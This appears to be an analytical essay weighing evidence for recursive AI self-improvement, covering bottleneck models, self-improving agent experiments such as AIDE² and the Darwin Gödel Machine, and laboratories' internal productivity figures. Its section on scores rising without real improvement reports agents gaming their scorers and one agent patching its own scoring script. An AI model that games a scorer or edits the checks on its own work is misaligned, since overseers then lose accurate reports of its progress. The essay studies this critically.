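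Other improvements have a low ceiling. If the low-level code that runs a model uses a chip at 50% of its potential, even a perfect programmer can only double the model's speed. In Burtsev's model, a whole approach to AI also has a limit, and progress gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left to it. If *R* starts at 2.5 and the transmitted research gain stays constant, *R* falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and to 0.25 nine-tenths of the way there. A new architecture or training method could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

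### Spurts and narrow acceleration

These limits mean that acceleration can be real but temporary. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI is good at making only the second stage cheaper. Cutting the cost of that stage tenfold reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold cut reduces the total only to $50.5 million, and no improvement in the second stage can take it below $50 million.

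The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second stage equals that stage's share of the cost. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 after the first tenfold improvement, so a feedback loop through this stage weakens as the stage improves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where checking is much more expensive, such as testing a new architecture.

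A company in the middle of a spurt could truthfully report that its growth rate was rising while its staff and chips stayed fixed. That would be important news, and it would satisfy the mathematical condition at that moment. But to justify extending the curve for ten years, the company would also have to show which parts of the process were improving and how much further each could improve.

Acceleration can also stay within a narrow set of skills. The AI loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. Both may depend on algorithmic efficiency, but broad capabilities might improve less with each further gain in efficiency, perhaps because they require data that nobody has.

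With a total elasticity of 1.1, efficiency accelerates. But if each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.2%, the elasticity for those capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and their growth slows down. The laboratory's training methods would then improve at an accelerating rate while its models' progress at, say, running a business slowed.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, probably in software, games, mathematics and other fields where computers can check the results. Faster progress in mathematical proofs would therefore be weak evidence of faster progress in other fields. But an AI system that is only good at algorithms could still find one that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples, which would make the acceleration broad.

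### The dispute over computing power for experiments

The most contested bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI could supply a vast number of researchers, but they would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the optimistic answer, or the alarming one. They consider AI systems that can do all AI research, and they ask whether *λ* is larger than *β*. They can estimate the ratio from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that

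*λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort*

If efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, the ratio is 1. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so if the ratio is above 1, each doubling supplies more than enough research effort to produce the next. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field and find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown.

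Tadepalli reports that their estimates of the ratio run from 1 to 4 and compares them with several others. A study of computer chess got 0.83, which would mean that progress fades. Tadepalli's own central estimate, for progress in running models rather than training them, is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. These studies are not all independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates.

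A ratio above 1 may not be enough if experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a laboratory increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. A value above 1 means each can largely replace the other, for example because careful thought makes some experiments unnecessary. The last column of the table uses *β* = 0.6 and *λ* = 0.7, and gives labour and computing power equal weight.

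| Elasticity of substitution | What must exceed 1 for explosive growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Self-feedback + *λ* | 1.1 |
| Exactly 1 | Self-feedback + *λ* × labour's weight | 0.75 |
| Below 1 | Self-feedback alone | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, the AI researchers eventually make no difference, because extra ideas can't be pursued until there are more chips. Explosive growth would then require past ideas to make new ones so much easier to find that human researchers could have caused it without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

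They tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. In their baseline model, laboratories responded by using far more computing per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58, well within the top row's range.

The second model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the newest AI models. Those AI models grew so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10. The second model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

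Neither number deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had to fill in many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and they assumed that research computing was always one-third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption determines their figure for how many large experiments each laboratory could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but they are very far apart.

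The baseline estimate has better data behind it, but it has a problem too. If its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers with a fixed number of chips could test ideas faster and faster. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this speedup doesn't happen, because better algorithms also make the newest AI model more powerful, and experiments have to scale with it. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is a reliable guide, chips are much less scarce, but a constant reduction in size doesn't change the condition in their model. To change it, AI would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments.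 Nobody has shown that this is happening, though a laboratory could check by recording how well its small tests predict the results of large ones.

The METR note does not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or simply asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling their researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding many automated researchers would probably achieve little more.

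## Experiments in which an AI system improves AI systems

A company's records mix the effects of AI with those of new staff and chips. Researchers can hold staff and chips fixed in an experiment, so small self-improving systems are good for testing for the feedback that the equations describe.

In nearly all of these systems, a program repeatedly proposes a change, runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps it if the score is good enough. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites some of the best programs found so far and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results.

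Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a feedback loop, but a weak one. The two figures imply that the component took up only about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved no more than about 5%.

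People also do a lot of the work around the loop. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system, built outside Google with the same method, that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This doesn't verify the Gemini figures, because checking them would require access to Google's training code.

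### Swapping the improver

AlphaEvolve's result shows that a loop can produce an improvement. To show recursion, researchers must also show that the improved system is better than its predecessor at producing the next improvement, with equal resources and on unseen tasks. They can test this by swapping one improver for another.

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten its own code for five generations. A researcher makes 20 copies of one starting agent and gives ten to the original agent to improve and ten to the fifth-generation agent. Both improvers run on the same language model and may spend $5,000 per copy. When the money runs out, the researcher scores the finished copies on tasks that neither improver has seen and that played no part in choosing between versions. If the starting agent solves 50% of these tasks, and the copies average 55% after the original agent improves them and 57% after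 the fifth-generation agent does, the fifth-generation agent is probably the better improver. Using ten copies for each improver makes it less likely that the difference is luck. The researcher can then repeat the test with the tenth generation to see whether the advantage is still growing.

Even if the later improver clearly beats the original, the result wouldn't show that progress is accelerating, because both start from the same agent. In normal use, the later improver would start from a better agent with fewer easy improvements left. Suppose the original improver added 5 points in the first generation. The later one might add 7 points to the old agent but only 3 to the current one. The gain per generation would then fall from 5 points to 3, which would fail Sunehag's criterion that each system make a comparable further improvement with less work.

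A simpler design is to run the whole loop twice, once with the improved agents doing the editing and once with the original agent doing all of it. Comparing the two runs shows whether updating the editing agent helped overall, but not which generation of the agent was better at editing.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests. Their system began with an archive containing one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and edited its code to add it. The modified agent joined the archive if it worked and could still edit code, even if it scored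 worse than its parent.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50% over a run of about two weeks. When the original agent made all the edits, the gains tapered off quickly. This is evidence that updating the agent that makes the edits helped, but the underlying language model and the rules for running the archive never changed.

The 50% score was also measured on tasks that had guided the search. On Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, the agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, which is better evidence of a general improvement. Some of the gain may have come from extra computation, since one of the new features was attempting a task several times and picking the best answer.

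The Darwin Gödel Machine's results have been partly replicated. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that a November 2026 paper on a rival method, ELITE, compared the two methods on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The initial agent scored 60.0%, ELITE's agent 85.6% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 86.7%. This supports the claim that such loops produce better coding agents, but it doesn't test whether those agents are better at improving agents.

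*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI for improving agents that do AI research. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness and keeps the new version if it scores higher with the same budget. The language models stay fixed.

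In eight days without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject that none of the tasks used for selection covered. In two more runs by the same team, two and four rewrites were kept, respectively.

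These are good results, though they come from the company that makes the product. But in the eight-day run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, and each new research agent became the next one it edited. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but the run couldn't show whether the new agents were better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately in an "ignition test", which is an improver swap. The agent the loop had produced by step 47 and the engineers' agent each ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, starting with the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new improver and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The new improver seemed to reach its final level in about 20 steps, against about 40 for the other, which would matter a great deal if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive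 because each improver had only three runs, and say a decisive test would be too expensive. They also didn't score the final agents from this test on the outside benchmarks.

### Scores that rise without real improvement

A process that repeatedly modifies an agent and keeps the highest-scoring version can appear to make progress when nothing has improved. Suppose an agent solves half of all possible tasks, and 99 rewrites of it are exactly as good. On a test of 100 tasks, luck alone typically moves each score about 5 points up or down. The best of the 99 will probably score around 62%, an apparent gain of 12 points. On a new set of tasks, that agent would score about 50%.

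An improver can also exploit its scorer by finding changes that raise the score without doing what the scorer is supposed to measure. Fresh tasks don't expose this if the new test has the same weakness. In a self-improving loop, the problem can build up because the loop keeps the agent that uses the trick, and later versions inherit it. The scores then rise over many generations, as they would if the system's ability were growing.

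Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents exploited the score on a task that AIDE² had not used for selection. Agents wrote low-level code for graphics chips and saw how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers then put the code into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent exploited the score in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, even though nobody had selected for honesty. The engineers' agent did so in 39%, only about three more cases than the final agent.

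AIDE² shows the research agent only a public score for each task and chooses which version to keep using a private score on data the agent can't see. The outside benchmarks are a further check, because comparing 99 rewrites on the same private score can still favour those that happen to suit that data.

Hidden data is not enough if the agent can change how the test runs. One of AIDE²'s private scoring scripts crashed on every case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this. The patch fixed a real fault, and Srikanth and colleagues present it as a repair rather than an exploit. But part of the rise in the private grade may have come from this change to the scoring, so the outside benchmarks are more convincing.

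Another defence is to reject suspicious changes before testing them. A method called RRSI uses a critic to look for edits that seem to target a particular benchmark. Huxiu reports that RRSI beat the same kind of search without these restrictions by up to 4.3 points on five benchmarks outside its training tasks.

### How much better the later improvers are

Evidence of recursion requires comparing an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, found only four studies (15%) that did this. In one, the original improver added 4.9 points and its updated version added 7.2. Another had mixed results.

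Two other papers use the simpler design, in which the original agent does all the editing in one version of the run. *SelfSearch* (2026) used it with coding agents, and *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) used it in a small exploratory experiment with agents for a task called Combat.

| Experiment | Comparison | Advantage of the updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² ignition test | Same start, three runs each | −0.002 on a grade of about 0.78 |
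| Study in the audit | Same start and budget | 2.3 points (7.2 against 4.9) |
| *SelfSearch*, with a GPT model | Evolving or fixed improver | 1.7 points |
| *SelfSearch*, with a DeepSeek model | Evolving or fixed improver | 2.9 points |
| *SelfImprove-Bench* | Evolving or fixed improver | 0.119 (1.326 against 1.207) |

Most of these differences favour the updated improver, so there is some evidence of recursion. The 2.3-point difference is the most impressive because the updated improver gained almost 50% more than the original from the same starting point. The other results are less clear. In *SelfSearch*, for instance, the fixed improver did slightly better in one of the lines of agents that used the GPT model.

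Fixed improvers also account for much of the progress. With a fixed improver, the Combat agent's score rose from 0.751 to 1.207, nearly 80% of the gain achieved with an evolving improver. A chart of the evolving improver's gain would therefore greatly exaggerate the contribution of recursion.

None of these differences shows how the advantage changes from one generation to the next. An updated improver that is 50% better could lead to another 50% improvement, or to hardly any. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring each updated improver on the same starting agents and budgets, and identifying which parts of the outer process stay fixed. These measurements, taken over several generations, would show whether the advantage was growing.

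In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### A model that edited its own weights

The experiments above changed the software around a language model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues let a model change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its own weights and its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could write code to edit the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal states. The researchers blocked the usual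 training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

In the main experiment, the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each version answered every problem eight times, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Accounts differ on whether these gains build on each other, but every session started from the original weights. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the same original model, so they are alternatives rather than successive steps. If their gains had added up, the final accuracy would have been about 68%. Huxiu reports eight successive rounds of improvement, and according to the paper's abstract, each edit improved on the last. But if the sessions were independent, three edits of different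 quality would arrive in rising order by chance one time in six.

*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the Rio Times' automated newsroom, also notes that the gains do not accumulate. The newsroom had found no independent replication by 26 November.

The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and after that fewer answers reached the length limit. The original model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and on one problem it repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. Fixing this is useful, but it may only work once, like removing duplicated text from training data. The Rio Times describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra had stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly, but it could not improve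 another small model that rarely repeated itself.

A second test was more clearly about diagnosis. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged part and restored the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Its change to the damaged part alone would have raised accuracy to 55%, so its other changes lowered it. Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks.

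The study therefore shows a model improving itself once, but provides no evidence yet that the improved model is better at improving models. An improver swap would be fairly easy, since each session that produced the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics chip. Fan and colleagues could give the original model and the edited model the same number of sessions on fresh copies of the original, then compare the edits. They leave further rounds to future work.

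### The cost of checking

An improvement loop uses resources on failed ideas as well as successful ones, and small improvements take a lot of testing to confirm. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve about half of their tasks. For a 4-point difference to be twice the typical error from chance, each version has to attempt about 1,250 independent tasks. A 2-point difference needs about 5,000. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the size of the improvement still roughly quadruples the testing. Testing therefore becomes a bottleneck if improvements get smaller as a system gets better.

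*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this overhead for agents that learn from a series of software and command-line tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than to do the tasks. Three methods that search for better skills or harnesses, including RRSI, used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks in every setting. Between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tax went on checking, mainly by running old and new versions on tasks the agent had already done. The share was highest for RRSI, so even a method designed to avoid false progress needed a lot of testing.

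The researchers compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about its failures, without testing whether the new version was better. It read the note before later tasks. The simple method matched or beat the accuracy of all three search methods and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average.

The results for one model on 89 command-line tasks show how much the accounting matters.

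| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| Short note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |
| Meta-Harness, a search method | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |

Meta-Harness used slightly fewer tokens than the note on the tasks alone, about 0.34 million fewer per task, but more than three times as many in total when its search is included. The two methods' accuracy differed by a single task, so neither was clearly more accurate. If Meta-Harness stopped searching and kept its saving per task, it would make up for the tokens used in the search after about 1,700 more tasks.

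Zhang, Li and Wang tested only two language models and one order of the command-line tasks, and they warn that other conditions could change the comparison. Their result also doesn't show that checking is wasteful, since an unchecked note could preserve a mistake. But an experiment that swaps one improver for another on the same budget has to include the cost of checking in that budget. An improver that finds better changes by testing ten times as many candidates may be no better per dollar than the one it replaced.

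## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

The companies that build the largest models also keep records of how their researchers use AI. Anthropic published such records in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. OpenAI did the same in two reports, both titled *Research acceleration*, in September and November 2026.

The figures measure different stages of research. Researchers and their AI agents write code and use it to complete tasks. Some of those tasks are experiments, some experiments produce a useful idea, and a few of those ideas end up in a better model. A gain at one stage can shrink at the next. If a laboratory's agents write ten times as much code, the laboratory may run only twice as many experiments, and if most of the extra experiments test poor ideas, the next model may be no better than it would have been otherwise. Most of the published figures cover the early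 stages, where output is easy to count.

### Code and agent hours

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The 80% figure leaves out scripts and experimental code. With those included, the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines.

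A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean that a team produces more. Engineers who used to write 1,000 lines a day could have Claude write 800 of them and still merge 1,000. Anthropic's count of lines per engineer is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the lines-of-code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad the total. But Claude may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people are encouraged to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.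 The engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company got more reliable software but didn't save four years of anyone's time.

OpenAI also counts how long its agents run. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for each human workday. Infobae reports that by October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. This measure counts eight hours an agent spends repeating a failed command the same as eight hours it spends fixing a serious bug.

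Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher's daily use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in the typical research employee's output from agents. The typical researcher had hardly used agents at the start of the year, so even a modest amount of output would be a large multiple of the starting figure.

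### Tasks that agents finish

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents complete a research task without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight.

The averages hide very large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower tasks.

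| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models (inference) | 25% |

Because the rates differ so much, the average can rise when no agent has improved. Suppose researchers use agents only to monitor training runs, where the success rate stays at 79%, and to write inference code, where it stays at 25%. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the average success rate is about 36%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and raise monitoring's share to 60%, the average rises to about 57%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported rise. Grouping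 tasks by length helps only a little, since a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same group.

The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers may trust agents with harder tasks as the agents get better. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. A doubling in seven months probably reflects some real progress, but nobody can say how much without giving old and new agents the same tasks.

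The grading adds more uncertainty. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, the human working time was an estimate, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for November.

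In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Can carry out" is generous, because people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Even in October, agents completed only about a third of tasks of that length on their own.

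Anthropic reports a much higher success rate than OpenAI, but the two companies' rates aren't comparable and don't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as good. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate copy of Claude graded the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. It may therefore miss mistakes that the user didn't notice. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, work that seems finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to fix.

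Anthropic has since added an automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Infobae, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models as raters, and the index would be inflated if they overestimate what a Claude-like system can do. It would also be inflated if staff increasingly preferred projects that suit Claude. Like the share of merged code, the index doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets done.

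In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' task data to argue against the more excited forecasts. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is more favourable than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Benchmark results would suggest 80% success on tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

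Some of this gap arises because METR's benchmark times newcomers to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Applying that ratio to OpenAI's figure would leave a gap of roughly two to seven times. Naam seems right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can be trusted to do in a real laboratory. But the required success rate also matters. At a rate near 50% rather than 80%, OpenAI's agents handle tasks of two to four hours, which is long enough to be useful if a researcher can quickly spot the failures.

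### The same test for every model

Fixed tests avoid the problem of changing delegation. With each release, Anthropic gives its new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

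This is the cleanest of Anthropic's measures, because the score is based on measured time and the task stays the same, but it is narrow. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. If code wastes 98% of its running time, removing all the waste makes it 50 times faster, but professionals have already tuned the code behind a major model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve result, a cut of about 1% in Gemini's training time, is a better guide to how much such code can still be improved, though it came from an older system. Developers may also start tuning for a test that their company repeats with every release, even if they don't mean to.

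OpenAI has its own set of tests for AI self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's descriptions of five of them:

- finding out why a real OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
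- improving an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power
- building a machine-learning model from competition data, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions

In November OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz describes a huge jump on the small-model training test, but he doesn't think the five tests give a great picture without experience of using the model inside the company. The tests cover tasks with a clear goal set by someone else, the kind of research work at which Anthropic finds Claude strongest. An outsider would need OpenAI's experiment logs and its chip to repeat the first two tests.

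### Experiments and ideas

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, and a researcher with more chips can run more experiments even without help from AI agents. Agents also make it easy to launch experiments that nobody thinks are very promising.

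OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for less help. Posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding sessions for troubleshooting experiments because attendance dropped. I see no reason to suspect inflation, since nobody set out to optimise the number of questions in a help channel. The decline is good evidence that agents have relieved one real bottleneck, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

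In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model would achieve after training on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80%, a method that reaches 70% has closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

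The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than write code quickly. They also had far more working time than two people on ordinary hours, who together put in about 80 hours a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The transfer problem matters most for the chain of self-improvement, because an idea that works only on small models won't improve the next Claude.

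Another Anthropic study looked at single decisions. Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestions with the human's choices. It preferred those of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

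These percentages overstate how often the models would beat researchers overall, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it picked moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in five, a model that beats them at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would beat them at about 29% of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is still useful for comparing models, though chance alone moves each figure by about 4 points.

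OpenAI asked its researchers whether people or AI had come up with the central ideas behind its recent models. According to Infobae, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra and said models helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

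Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further, saying that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the company's 2026 models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The accounts are compatible, because AI can contribute a useful change to someone else's design without supplying the central idea. But they rely on people's memories of who thought of what. Researchers may understate AI's role because they don't want to credit a tool with the best part of the work, and executives may overstate it because they like the idea of a tool that invents things.

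OpenAI's staff also think they are still better than agents at choosing research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but had no confidence that the advantage would last.

### Asking researchers and testing them

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

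iXBT reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff a less direct question: what would they give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, and in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to staff, accepting a cut from ten people to six implies that respondents value the agents as if they made each person about 1.67 times as productive. If the elasticity of output to research labour is 0.5, the implied multiplier on output is only 1.29. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

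People may value the agents partly because they have got used to them. A team that has reorganised its work around agents would be worse off if it suddenly lost them than if it had never had them.

A 2025 trial by METR showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

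The slowdown is out of date, because those programmers used tools from early 2025. Their overestimate of AI's benefit is more relevant today. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they did, and even a 2.7-fold gain would be very large.

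In February 2026, METR reported on its attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part before took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because some programmers would not take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps these people and tasks most, so the true gain was likely larger. METR also surveyed technical workers in 2026, but surveys rely on self-reported estimates, which proved wrong in the 2025 trial.

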